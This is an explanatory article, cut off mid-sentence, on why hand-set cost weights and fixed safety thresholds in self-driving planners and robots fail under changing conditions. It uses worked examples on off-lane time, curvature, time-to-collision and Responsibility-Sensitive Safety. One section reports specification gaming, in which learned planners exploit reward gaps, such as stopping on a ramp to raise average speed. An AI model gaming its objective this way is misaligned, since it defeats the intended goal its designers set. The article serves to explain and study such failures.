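# Why Hand-Written Safety Costs and Fixed Thresholds Fail When Conditions Change

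## Cost functions, safety limits and how they can be wrong

A cost function is a formula that assigns a number to an automated system's behaviour, and the system is designed to keep that number low. Engineers use cost functions to tell self-driving cars and robots what to avoid. They usually add safety thresholds, which are fixed limits on a measured quantity, such as a minimum distance to the car ahead. Behaviour that crosses a threshold counts as unsafe. The costs, thresholds, and related rules and priorities make up the system's specification.

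Writing a good specification is hard because the danger of an action often depends on circumstances. Driving at fifty kilometres an hour is normal on a dry, empty road but reckless on the same road in fog. A hazard is context-dependent when its seriousness varies with speed, weather, visibility or what other people are doing. A formula with fixed numbers handles such a hazard only if the designer thought to include the relevant circumstances.

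Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, write a reward function and maximise it, while people in motion planning and control theory write a cost function and minimise it. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) compare these terms in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. Cost is reward with the sign reversed, so a mistake in one is the same mistake in the other.

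### From sensors to a path

A driving system has to work out what is around the car (perception), what those things will do next (prediction), and what the car should do (planning). A 2025 conference talk that AI Engineer wrote up used the same division for Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the company's model in more detail. One part merges data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a picture of the objects on the road. Another part, trained on images and language, handles rarer scenes, such as a burning vehicle ahead when the lanes are clear. A decoder uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and generate trajectories for the car. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in a drive or, here, in the next few seconds of one.

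A self-driving system can use costs and thresholds at several points. One is the planner, which chooses the path and speed. *DriveFuture* (2026) describes the Predictive Driver Model, a rule-based planner common in research that simulates a set of candidate trajectories, scores them and picks the highest-scoring one. Costs can also be used earlier, in training. Waymo, for example, trains its driver in simulation with rewards and penalties. Limits can also be applied after a trajectory is proposed. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a separate onboard layer checks every proposed trajectory against hard physical constraints and traffic laws, and acts as a backstop if the trajectory breaks one. The post does not give the size of any penalty or the value of any limit.

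### A cost with three terms

To score driving, a designer has to measure progress, collisions, compliance with the law, fuel use, the passenger's comfort and the interests of everyone outside the car, and then, as Knox and colleagues put it, combine them into a single number. Designers usually multiply each measurement by a weight and add up the results. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found this method to be typical of learned driving planners.

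A published example comes from NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planners on recordings of real drives. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) writes out its three weighted terms: 5 for time to collision, 5 for progress and 2 for comfort. Turned round into a cost, they read:

cost = 5 × (1 − T) + 5 × (1 − P) + 2 × (1 − C)

T is 1 if the car's time to collision is always long enough, and 0 otherwise. P is progress along the route, from 0 to 1. C is 1 if the ride is comfortable, and 0 otherwise.

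Suppose a car comes up behind a slow truck with faster traffic in the next lane. On path A, the car brakes hard and stays behind the truck. On path B, it moves smoothly into a gap that is too small.

| | Time to collision | Progress | Comfort | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | passes: 0 | 0.6: 2 | fails: 2 | 4 |
| Path B | fails: 5 | 1.0: 0 | passes: 0 | 5 |

The planner takes path A, but other teams choose different weights. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of one planner, Qwen-Drive, trained it with weights of 6 for progress, 4 for time to collision and 2 for comfort. With those weights, path A costs 4.4 and path B costs 4, so the car cuts in. Shifting two of the weights by one point each was enough to change the decision on the same road. Qwen-Drive's full reward also rewards staying close to what the human driver did,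 so the real planner might well stay put.

Some outcomes should not be offset by good performance elsewhere. NAVSIM therefore multiplies the weighted sum by further terms for at-fault collisions and for leaving the drivable area. *Driving on Registers* (2026) explains that added terms allow a compromise between, say, comfort and progress, whereas a zero in a multiplied term makes the whole score zero. Someone still had to choose the values of these terms, and in Zhu and colleagues' account of the scoring, the collision term is 0.5 for hitting a static object and 0 for other at-fault collisions.

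### A budget for cost

Another approach keeps safety in a separate account. The standard form is the constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process describes a task as a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that an action taken in one state leads to another; a policy is a rule for choosing actions. The constrained version adds a cost and a limit on it. In the notation of Low, Gong and Kumar (2026), in *TraCeS*, the problem is to find the policy that will

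maximise E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ b

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, R is the reward, C is the cost (never negative), and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. E is the average over the trajectories the policy produces. The goal is to collect as much reward as possible on average while keeping the average total cost at or below the budget b.

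Say C adds one point for every second the car spends within a metre of a parked vehicle, γ is 1, and b is 3. A policy is then acceptable only if it averages at most three such seconds per drive, however quickly the car reaches its destination. Because b limits only the average, a policy with no such seconds in nine drives and thirty in the tenth also passes. Li and colleagues distinguish this kind of constraint from hard constraints that apply at every step, which are safer and more conservative.

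*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual solution, which is to turn the constraint back into a penalty. The algorithm maximises reward minus λ times the amount by which cost exceeds the budget, and it adjusts λ as it runs. λ is a weight like the 5s and the 2 in the driving score, but it improves on those hand-set weights because nobody has to guess its value.

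The algorithm cannot find the cost function C or the threshold b this way, so the designer must supply both. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) treats them as two parts of one constraint. They only make sense together, since doubling every cost and the threshold leaves the constraint unchanged. The length of the drive also matters, because a limit of three bad seconds is stricter over an hour than over a minute. Low and colleagues argue, using the example of a car leaving its lane, that the right form of the cost and the right tolerance both depend on context. If so, no single pair of C and b is correct everywhere, at least when C leaves out the context.

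### Four kinds of error

Nearly every quantity in these formulas is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the outcome people care about. Time to collision, for example, is a proxy for nobody getting hurt. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, sorted faulty proxies by whether they give the right concerns the wrong weight, capture a concern with the wrong quantity, or measure it over too small an area. Driving specifications rely heavily on fixed limits and on many rules at once, so it helps to divide their errors slightly differently.

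**The cost function can leave out something that matters.** A delivery robot's cost function may penalise bumping into people and walls but not parking across a wheelchair ramp. Similarly, the first version of NAVSIM's score gave no weight to driving in the correct direction. Zhu and colleagues built 42 pairs of trajectories that matched closely on everything the score measured, except that one trajectory in each pair went against the traffic. The wrong-way trajectories covered 8.8 metres against the traffic on average, but the mean difference in score was only about 0.00002.

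**A cost function can give two things the wrong relative weight.** If a taxi's planner gives the same penalty to a minute's delay and a near miss with a cyclist, it will accept the near miss to save two minutes. Wrong weights are not always harmful. In a traffic simulation by Pan and colleagues, penalizing lane changes too little made the driving worse by the true measure, but penalizing acceleration too little did not.

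**A limit is right only in some conditions.** A two-second gap to the car ahead suits dry asphalt but is far too short on ice. The designer measures the right thing but fixes the acceptable value too early, though one could also call this an omission, since the rule leaves out the ice. The second version of NAVSIM has many such values. *CodeWAM* (2026) lists the ones for travel in an oncoming lane, outside intersections and within a one-second window, which are the same on a blind bend as on an open straight: under 2 metres carries no penalty, 2 to 6 metres halves the direction score, and 6 metres or more reduces it to zero.

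Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, waive a penalty wherever the human driver in the recording broke the same rule, so that a planner does not lose points for briefly using the opposite lane to get round an obstacle. This relies on the human driver's judgement of each scene, which works for scoring a benchmark, but a car on the road has no recording of a human handling the same moment. Cao and colleagues also concede that the waiver can hide real failures, because people drive badly too.

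Thresholds also fail to distinguish between plans that pass. In 274 of 450 difficult scenes, Zhu and colleagues found that several plans from one planner tied for the top score, although some wobbled more than others.

**Rules interact.** Suppose a robot must stop whenever a person is within two metres and must also clear doorways promptly. Someone standing in a doorway will then make it shuffle back and forth. Li and colleagues give an example from driving. Designers often reward a car for staying near the centre of its lane because this helps it learn to keep to the road. This is an example of reward shaping, in which designers reward behaviour thought to lead to success as well as success itself. Combined with rewards for safety, the lane-centre reward can leave the car following slow traffic indefinitely, which neither reward was meant to encourage. According to the survey, too many terms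 make tuning harder and give the learner conflicting signals.

A specification is over-engineered when it has so many hand-added terms, rules or exceptions that they interact in ways its designers did not foresee. Waymo similarly criticises the early industry's habit of building a separate module for each detection task, which it calls "modular spaghetti", and it now prefers to let data replace "brittle human priors". This criticism is more about how software recognises things than how it weighs dangers, and Waymo keeps hard limits in its final check.

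### Failure through novelty and through optimisation

A flawed specification can work well for a long time and then fail, sometimes because the system meets a situation that nobody foresaw. The general term is distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was designed or trained on and those it meets in use. Cao and colleagues measured how much this can hurt a learned planner. They generated artificial camera views of recorded scenes, some from the car's original position and some from positions it might have drifted to. The planner's score fell from 61.0 on the original positions to 44.2 on the others, while its ability to pick out road, walkway and vehicles hardly changed. A fixed limit has the same problem in a simpler form, because its value stays the same when the weather changes.

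A cost function can also fail without anything unexpected happening. In specification gaming, also called reward hacking, the system searches for low-cost behaviour and finds some that scores well on the written objective without achieving the intended one. In the traffic simulation, Pan and colleagues wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Small neural networks learned to merge a car onto a highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks kept the car stopped on the ramp. Average speed rose because the many cars on the highway no longer had to slow down, but the average journey time rose too. The ramp and the traffic had been in the simulation from the start, but the larger networks were better at exploiting the difference between the reward and the goal.

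Milder versions of this occur with real driving scores, as expected from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when it becomes a target. Zhu and colleagues compared planners before and after their developers trained them on the NAVSIM score or something close to it. ReCogDrive's score rose from 0.863 to 0.905, but its compliance with driving direction fell from 0.980 to 0.967 and the wobble in its planned heading more than tripled. But another planner, NoRD, improved on both the score and driving direction, perhaps because it started lower and had more room for genuine improvement.

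The two kinds of failure can also occur together. Zhu and colleagues ran ReCogDrive in a simulator with two ways of carrying out its plans. Extra training raised the score by 0.218 when a simulated controller steered the car along the plan, but lowered it by 0.236 when the car reproduced the plan exactly. Testing with the controller alone would not have revealed this drop. Zhu and colleagues offer one possible explanation, which they haven't claimed to prove, that the controller had been smoothing out faults in the plans, so training never had to correct them.

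The right repair depends on whether the failure came from unfamiliar conditions or from a planner exploiting a gap in its cost function. Testing in more varied situations helps with unfamiliar conditions, but a planner that exploits a gap may behave worse as its planning improves. Outsiders seldom have enough information to tell which problem a commercial vehicle has. The best public document is often a Part 573 report, which a manufacturer must send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, within five working days of determining that a vehicle has a safety defect, including one in its software. NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2015) requires the manufacturer to describe the defect, the risk, the events that led to the determination, the number of vehicles and the remedy, but does not require code, cost weights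 or thresholds.

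## Time off-lane and curvature: a worked example

Low and colleagues show how a measurable quantity that seems natural to limit can make a poor safety constraint. Their examples are time outside the lane and curvature, which is how sharply a car turns. A driver who meets a pothole or a wild animal may have to leave the lane for a moment. That may be fine at low speed but unacceptable at high speed on a clear road, or in bad weather. The right response also depends on how big the pothole is and what the animal is doing.

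Low and colleagues use the pothole case to motivate a method that learns limits from people's verdicts on whole drives, but they did not test the case itself. Their main experiments used 12 standard simulated tasks, such as running down an avenue without crossing its boundaries, in which each step has a safety cost of 0 or 1 and the limit is always 25. A few lines of arithmetic are enough to check their argument about the pothole.

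Tesla's engineers ran into much the same problem. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the company's AI team, described a puddle on a two-way road. To get round it, the car has to enter the oncoming lane, which a cost function would normally penalise. Elluswamy said it is hard to write down how the unpleasantness of the puddle compares with the risk of the oncoming lane, although anyone who can see that the lane is clear for a long way knows the car should go round. In another of his clips, a car waits for chickens to finish crossing, and in a third, a car reverses and drives round geese that are standing still. A minimum distance to the nearest bird would not determine whether the car should wait or go round. Elluswamy was promoting the neural network that replaced Tesla's hand-written planning, and the clips show it succeeding, so the talk is better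 evidence of why Tesla gave up on written costs than of how reliably the network drives.

### Limiting time off-lane

Consider three drives, with numbers invented for illustration. Each car crosses the centre line of a two-way road.

| Drive | Time off-lane | Speed | Distance off-lane | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Going round a pothole on a quiet street | 3 s | 20 km/h | 17 m | Yes |
| Drifting across in rain, near oncoming traffic | 1 s | 110 km/h | 31 m | No |
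| Using the empty oncoming lane to miss a stopped lorry | 2 s | 110 km/h | 61 m | Yes |

If the cost is one point per second off-lane, accepting the pothole detour requires a limit of at least 3 and rejecting the drift requires a limit below 1, so no single limit does both. Raising the cost per second does not help, because it multiplies both costs by the same factor.

The obvious fix is to account for speed. Multiplying time by speed gives the distance the car travels outside its lane, about 17 metres for the pothole and 31 for the drift. A limit of 25 metres now classifies both correctly.

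This rule also fails in the lorry case. The car avoiding the lorry covers 61 metres in the other lane, so the limit would have to be at least 61 metres to allow that and below 31 metres to forbid the drift. A more complex formula, such as one that squares the speed, would also fail. Both cars were doing 110 km/h and the one avoiding the lorry was off-lane for longer, so any formula that uses only time and speed, and increases with time, gives that car the higher cost.

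So the designer accounts for traffic by counting only the metres a car drives with another vehicle approaching. The pothole and lorry drives now have a cost of zero, and the drift still has a cost of 31. This fails when a car pulls out to pass a cyclist just before the crest of a hill. Its sensors detect nothing coming, so the cost is zero, but there may well be a car over the crest. The designer then has to add how far ahead the sensors can see.

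Published rules have the same problem. According to *CodeWAM*, the lane-keeping term in the second version of the NAVSIM benchmark penalises a car for being more than half a metre from the centreline of its route for 2 seconds, except at intersections. This term would wrongly fail the pothole and lorry drives, and would wrongly pass the drift if the car was back near the centreline within 2 seconds.

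NAVSIM also has a direction score that limits oncoming travel, and this does penalise the drift. A car at 110 km/h covers 31 metres in the one-second window, far above the 6 metres at which the score drops to zero. But the car avoiding the lorry is going just as fast and also gets zero. The car going round the pothole covers 5.6 metres and gets half marks. The direction score therefore separates slow cars from fast ones, but it doesn't distinguish the necessary manoeuvre from the dangerous one. NAVSIM relies on its terms for collisions and time to collision for that.

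Cao and colleagues waive a penalty when the recorded human broke the same rule, but here the waiver excuses the fast detour and not the slow one. In the formula that *CodeWAM* gives, the waiver applies only when the human scored zero on the same term. A human who swerves round the lorry at 110 km/h scores zero, so a planner that does the same is not penalised. A human who creeps round the pothole at 20 km/h scores one half, so a planner that does the same still receives the half penalty. This follows from the formula and is not a measured result, but it is a small example of a brief warning from Low and colleagues that an over-engineered specification could have unintended consequences.

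### What adding features can and cannot fix

A formula gives the same cost to any two drives that match on everything it measures. If one is acceptable and the other isn't, no choice of weights or limit will separate them, and the designer has to find a new feature that does. The new feature separates that pair and perhaps many others, but it may not separate pairs nobody has thought of. Designers often learn that a feature is missing only when such a pair turns up, possibly on a public road.

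Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, said in an interview for Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that you cannot "just enumerate a set of variables" that are enough to make a good driver. He was talking about how software should describe the objects around a car, not about costs. But a cost function can only use what the software has described, so a variable missing from the description is also missing from the cost.

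This doesn't prove that a written rule must fail. Speed, time, approaching traffic and sight distance together separate all the drives above, and a long enough list of features could separate any set of drives that really differ. A constrained Markov decision process also allows such a rule, because its cost can depend on anything in the state, which can include rain and the brow of a hill.

A fixed limit can accommodate a tolerance that changes with conditions. Suppose 4 seconds off-lane is tolerable on the quiet street but only half a second near oncoming traffic in the rain. If we divide each second's cost by the tolerance for the conditions and set the limit at 1, the pothole detour has a cost of 0.75 and passes, while the drift has a cost of 2 and fails. But somebody still has to supply the right tolerance for every set of conditions, which is most of the original problem.

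One well-chosen feature can also replace many poor ones. *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora, 2026) describes a planner that predicts where nearby vehicles will be and estimates the probability of hitting one. The speed of an oncoming car and the size of the gap both affect that probability. A planner that uses it could distinguish the drift from the lorry drive without a special rule about oncoming lanes. It would still depend on its predictions, though, and it can't predict the movements of a car its sensors haven't detected.

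### Limiting curvature

Curvature is one divided by the radius of a turn, so a bend with a radius of 50 metres has a curvature of 0.02 per metre. What the tyres have to withstand is the car's sideways acceleration, which is

lateral acceleration = speed² × curvature

At 8 metres per second (29 km/h), the 50-metre bend produces a lateral acceleration of about 1.3 m/s², which is a gentle turn. At 25 metres per second (90 km/h), it produces 12.5 m/s². The speed is about three times higher and the acceleration almost ten times higher, but the curvature is the same, so a limit on curvature either allows both turns or rules out both.

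Whether the car can hold the turn depends on grip. On a flat road, the tyres can provide a lateral acceleration of at most roughly the friction coefficient times gravity (9.8 m/s²). The figures below for dry, wet and snowy roads come from *muSync-GS* (2026), which generates driving videos of hazardous roads and uses friction measurements from earlier road tests. The ice row assumes a coefficient of 0.1.

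| Surface | Friction coefficient | Greatest lateral acceleration | Top speed on the 50 m bend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 0.8 to 1.0 | 7.8 to 9.8 m/s² | 71 to 80 km/h |
| Wet road | about 0.6 | 5.9 m/s² | 62 km/h |
| New snow | 0.20 to 0.25 | 2.0 to 2.5 m/s² | 36 to 40 km/h |
| Ice | 0.1 (assumed) | 1.0 m/s² | 25 km/h |

At 90 km/h the car slides off the bend even on the best dry road. At 29 km/h it has plenty of grip on a dry road and enough on new snow, but it slides on ice.

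Adding features works better for curvature than for time off-lane, because we know from physics which features matter. Speed, curvature and friction almost entirely determine whether a car can hold a turn on a flat road. However, friction is hard to know before the car reaches the bend.

*VLM-CASE* (2026) compares controllers that are given the road condition with controllers that are not. On dry and wet roads, all of them completed every run and kept to the lane almost equally well. On simulated snow with a friction coefficient of 0.2, a controller with fixed safety limits left the lane in curves. The controller that was given the snowy road condition lowered its friction value, slowed to an average of 44 km/h before each curve, and stayed on the road. In effect, the experiment tested how a car should respond to snow that has already been identified, which is an easier problem than detecting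 it.

In the same experiment, the car's average distance from its intended path was a misleading measure of lane keeping. On snow, the controllers that failed had an average error of about 5 centimetres, compared with 20 for the one that succeeded. The failed runs ended as soon as the car left the lane, so their averages came mostly from the easy driving beforehand.

### When a car needs to swerve

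Limits on curvature can also forbid a turn that the car ought to make. Suppose an animal steps out 30 metres ahead and the car has to move 2 metres sideways to miss it. The car turns one way for 15 metres and then the other way for 15 metres to straighten up, moving 1 metre sideways in each half. A car with constant curvature κ moves sideways by about κx²/2 over a distance x, so

κ = 2 × 1 / 15² ≈ 0.009 per metre

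The curve has a radius of about 112 metres. At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), the lateral acceleration is 2 m/s², which uses about a quarter of the available grip on a dry road. On new snow it uses nearly all the available grip, and on ice the car can't follow the curve at that speed.

Now suppose the designer was thinking of fast roads and banned any turn tighter than a radius of 200 metres. In 30 metres the car can then move only 1.1 metres sideways, so it hits the animal unless it can brake in time. It would need 40 metres to move the full 2 metres. The ban rules out a swerve with a sideways acceleration of 2 m/s², but it allows a 200-metre turn at 90 km/h, which produces 3.1 m/s² and would put the car off the road on new snow.

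A penalty is more flexible than a ban, but its size is hard to get right. Say the planner adds 1 penalty point for every metre of turning tighter than a 200-metre radius and 50 points for driving through a pothole. Swerving out and back takes 60 metres of such turning and adds 60 points, so the car drives through the pothole. If the designer raises the pothole penalty to 100, the car swerves round every pothole, however shallow. The penalty needs to depend on the pothole's depth, as Low and colleagues' list of circumstances suggests.

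Tightening the curvature limit can also make the limit on time off-lane harder to meet. With the 200-metre limit, moving out and back takes 80 metres instead of 60, which adds more than a second to the manoeuvre at 15 metres per second. The car may spend some of that extra time outside the lane. A designer who tightens the curvature limit to make the ride smoother may therefore have to relax the limit on time off-lane, or the car will have no legal way round the obstacle. Some published reward functions also penalise lane changes, which further favours staying in the lane.

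### Retuning the weights for each scenario

In practice, engineers often keep the same formula and adjust its weights. In *Parameter Tuning Under Uncertain Road Perception in Driver Assistance Systems* (2025), Greiser, Rathgeber and colleagues, from BMW and two German universities, work with a planner whose cost function includes both quantities from the example, distance from the lane centre and curvature. They report that the best weights depend on the vehicle and the scenario, and that experts often set them by hand. They write that this becomes "too costly or even infeasible" as driver assistance covers more scenarios.

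The researchers automated part of the tuning. They started with ten randomly generated sets of weights, each defining a slightly different idea of good lane keeping. A planner that used those weights directly would not achieve the best result, because the car's estimate of the lane's position contains errors. They therefore searched for the planner weights that would come closest to each ideal despite the errors. The search took 2.5 hours on average. On 132 seconds of driving not used in the search, the resulting weights lowered the cost by an average of 4.13%, and by 15% in the best case, but three of the ten sets did slightly worse.

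Greiser and colleagues say this is faster than manual tuning but give no figure for the hours an expert needs. They also split their recordings so that the training and test driving were similar, and all the driving was lane keeping. The 4% gain is evidence that hand-set weights can be improved within one kind of scenario, but it doesn't show how well the new weights would work in another.

Martinez-Baselga and colleagues, who tested changing scenarios, note that engineers usually tune a planner's weights in advance and leave them fixed while the car drives. In their system, a language model reads a description of the scene and sets six weights on a scale of 1 to 10. Its instructions include example rules, such as raising the penalty for leaving the lane centre when vehicles are in the next lane, and lowering the penalty on large steering angles when the car needs to steer fast. These rules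 are sensible responses to the drift and the swerve, but they are also more hand-written rules.

The researchers tested the system on a simulated ramp where the car had to yield to another vehicle, merge and then speed up. In one description, they told the language model to put safety before progress. With the resulting weights, the car merged safely but then drove slowly. In the other description, they said the car had already merged and the road ahead was clear. The weight on speed rose from 3 to 7 and the weight on collision risk fell from 8 to 5. When they used these weights from the start, the car hit the other vehicle.

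The crash happened even though the planner also had a very large, fixed penalty for any path with more than a 5% estimated chance of collision. Switching from the cautious weights to the faster ones after the merge gave good behaviour throughout. This is only one manoeuvre, and the researchers wrote the scene descriptions themselves. The user must also approve each change before it takes effect. That suits a passenger who feels sick and wants a smoother ride, but a driver with an animal 30 metres ahead has only about two seconds to react.

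Separate weights for each scenario may matter less than these examples suggest. In *PlannerForge*, Gao, Müller and colleagues (2026) confirm that people who test planners set the cost weights by hand, and they asked a language model to improve one planner's default settings. Across 400 simulated scenarios, the new settings raised the planner's success rate from 50.4% to 70.2% and cut its collision rate from 19.0% to 8.4%. The model proposed weights 15 times, for batches of 50 to 400 scenarios, and returned the same set every time.

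A single better set of weights removed more than half of the collisions, so much of the apparent need for constant retuning may come from poor defaults. The exact percentages are hard to apply to real traffic because the other vehicles in these tests followed fixed paths and did not react to the car. The language model also tuned weights only for whole batches of scenarios, so the experiment can't show how many of the remaining collisions separate weights for each scenario would have prevented.

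## Fixed safe distances and time-to-collision limits

Time to collision is the gap between two road users divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. If a car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) is 40 metres behind a lorry travelling at 20 metres per second, its time to collision is 40 / 10 = 4 seconds. Engineers use the measure in collision warnings and simulators, some regulations refer to it, and the NAVSIM score includes it. Time to collision improves on a plain distance limit because it accounts for closing speed.

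Suppose one car is 5 metres behind another and both are travelling at 30 metres per second. The closing speed is zero, so the time to collision is infinite and the cars satisfy any time-to-collision limit. Jiao, Calvert and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* that a time limit is equivalent to a minimum gap of the limit multiplied by the closing speed. At equal speeds, that minimum gap is zero.

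When two cars travel 5 metres apart at the same speed, a time-to-collision limit gives no warning until the front car slows down. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s², the time to collision falls below 1.5 seconds, a common limit, after about 0.37 seconds. If the rear car takes another half second to respond, the gap is by then 2 metres and closing at 7 metres per second. Even if the rear car then brakes just as hard, it hits the front car about 0.3 seconds later.

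### One limit for every road

Time to collision is a surrogate safety measure, a quantity researchers use in place of crash counts because crashes are rare. Any limit on it involves a trade-off, because lowering the limit reduces false alarms but makes warnings come later or not at all.

According to *Simulating the Unseen* (2025), researchers don't agree on which time-to-collision values between about 1 and 2.5 seconds are dangerous, and many encounters below 1.5 seconds end safely. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) contrasts the 1.5-second limit with the 1.15 seconds that one study found by statistically grouping its own measurements, and concludes that limits are specific to the site and the study. As Jiao and colleagues point out, the same three seconds could be dangerous for cars rushing along a highway, but not necessarily for cars slowing down towards an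 urban junction or cooperating in a lane change.

Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Driving risk emerges from the required two-dimensional joint evasive acceleration*, measured how much a stricter limit shortens the warning time. They set each measure's limit so that it would trigger false alarms in a chosen share of 44,180 crash-free encounters recorded in ordinary traffic in Germany, China and the United States. They then replayed 658 reconstructed crashes and noted when each measure began a warning that lasted until impact. The table shows the median warning time.

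| Measure | About 10% false alarms | About 0.5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 0.7 s | 0.3 s |
| Two-dimensional time to collision | 1.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Evasive acceleration | 1.8 s | 1.1 s |

People take about 1 to 1.3 seconds on average to brake for an obstacle, according to Jiao and colleagues, so neither limit on ordinary time to collision would have given a typical driver enough time. Relaxing the limit further would alert drivers too often. Cheng and colleagues estimate that a limit with 10% false alarms already produces an alert every 3.8 minutes in city traffic and every 11 minutes on highways.

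Cheng and colleagues' own measure, evasive acceleration, is the smallest constant relative acceleration, in any direction, that would keep two road users from colliding. In one of their examples, a car yields to another at a junction. Two versions of time to collision reached their lowest values, 1.37 and 1.64 seconds, when the cars needed only another 0.07 m/s² of acceleration to miss each other. A moment later both jumped to infinity. A planner trained to avoid low values would therefore receive its largest penalty just as it finished resolving the conflict.

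The new measure doesn't solve the tailgating problem, though, because it starts from a prediction of where the two vehicles will go if neither reacts. If that prediction assumes constant speeds, two cars 5 metres apart, both travelling at 30 metres per second, never collide, so the required evasive acceleration is zero. The measure also doesn't account for how severe a collision would be.

A fixed limit can work well within one kind of traffic. Jiao and colleagues tested several measures on 66 near-crashes from an American study of instrumented cars. A time-to-collision limit of 4.2 seconds caught 62 of them with no false alarms. However, 64 of the 66 involved a vehicle directly in front or behind, which is where the measure works best. The researchers also chose the limit using the same 66 events and checked for false alarms only in the first three seconds of each. *Minimising Missed and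 False Alarms* reports that time-to-collision warnings often miss conflicts in congested traffic and give false alarms during lane changes and parking.

Jiao and colleagues' alternative is to fix how unusual a gap may be and let the gap itself vary. Their model learns how far apart road users normally stay in a given context, which includes their speeds, directions and vehicle lengths. If F is the share of normal encounters that are at least as close as the present one, then the probability that n normal encounters would all be less close is

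C = (1 − F)ⁿ

The system warns when C exceeds one half. With n = 17, the value that worked best on the near-crashes, it warns when the gap is among the closest 4% for its context. A gap that is acceptable in slow traffic can therefore trigger a warning on a highway.

The researchers trained the model on lane changes on German highways and tested it on the American near-crashes, from more than 15 years earlier. It detected 63 of the 66 and gave three false alarms. That is about as good as the tuned time-to-collision limit, but it didn't require anyone to write a separate rule for each kind of encounter.

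*Learning collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale* (Jiao, Calvert and colleagues, 2026) developed this into a generalised measure that covers rear-end, merging and crossing encounters and outperformed existing measures on them. Road surface condition was among the strongest influences on its risk estimates. Such a measure still treats common behaviour as safe, so if most drivers follow too closely in fog, a dangerous gap in fog will not look unusual.

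### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Another way to deal with tailgating is to calculate the gap a car would need if the car in front suddenly braked. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, proposed this in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, is a set of rules for following, cutting in, giving way and driving where visibility is poor. A car that keeps to the rules should never cause a crash, provided the model's assumptions hold. The minimum following distance is

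d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_r) − v_f² / (2 b_f)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate at up to a before it responds, and then brakes at b_r or harder. The front car brakes at no more than b_f.

In this example, both cars travel at 30 m/s, the response time is 0.5 seconds, and the acceleration is 2 m/s². The rear car brakes at 4 m/s² and the front car at 8 m/s².

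| Term | What it measures | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| v_r ρ | Travel during the response time | 15.0 m |
| ½ a ρ² | Extra travel if the rear car is accelerating | 0.3 m |
| (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_r) | Rear car's braking distance, from 31 m/s | 120.1 m |
| − v_f² / (2 b_f) | Front car's braking distance | − 56.3 m |
| d | Minimum gap | about 79 m |

By this rule, the 5-metre gap that passed every time-to-collision limit is 74 metres too short. But the rule depends on the braking values it assumes. If a slippery road halves both values, the minimum gap rises to about 143 metres. If a driver keeps the dry-road gap of 79 metres on that road and the car in front brakes fully, the following car hits the stopped one at 16 metres per second (58 km/h).

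Koopman, Osyk and Weast examined this weakness in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019). Weast worked for Intel, which then owned Mobileye, so the criticism came partly from within the company behind the model. They pointed out that braking depends on friction and slope, that vehicles differ in their brakes, tyres and loads, and that the two cars may be on different surfaces. The next table applies the formula to some of these cases, using illustrative values.

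| Situation at 30 m/s | Rear car's braking | Front car's braking | Minimum gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level, dry road | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 79 m |
| Dry road, 6% downhill | 3.4 m/s² | 7.4 m/s² | 96 m |
| Both cars on a slippery road | 2 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 143 m |
| Only the rear car on a slippery patch | 2 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 199 m |

A designer could avoid the problem by always requiring the worst-case gap of 199 metres, but at 30 metres per second that is a gap of more than six seconds. On a busy road, other drivers would keep moving into it, and the car would have to drop back each time. Longer gaps also reduce the number of cars a lane can carry. If every car is 5 metres long and keeps the minimum gap, a lane carries about 1,280 cars an hour at 79 metres and 730 at 143 metres. Koopman and colleagues called this a loss of permissiveness, meaning that the rule forbids too much safe driving.

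The reply is that the formula is general and only its parameters need to change. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had already written that the values could differ for wet roads, ice and snow. Koopman and colleagues similarly suggested dividing driving conditions into many small sets, each with its own values. So the two sides largely agree that no single set of values works for every road.

Like curvature limits, the formula requires knowing the road's grip in advance, but it also requires knowing how hard the car in front can brake. If either is unknown, the designer has to assume the worst case or accept some risk. Anyone reading the formula can at least see which braking value the designer assumed. A learned measure of risk may adapt to more conditions, but its assumptions are harder to inspect.

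### Robots beside people

Factories use a similar calculation for robot arms that work without a fence. The robot must stop before a person can reach it, so it needs a protective separation distance. The International Organization for Standardization set out the formula in ISO/TS 15066 in 2016 and moved the specification's content into its main industrial robot standard, ISO 10218, in 2025. In simplified form it is

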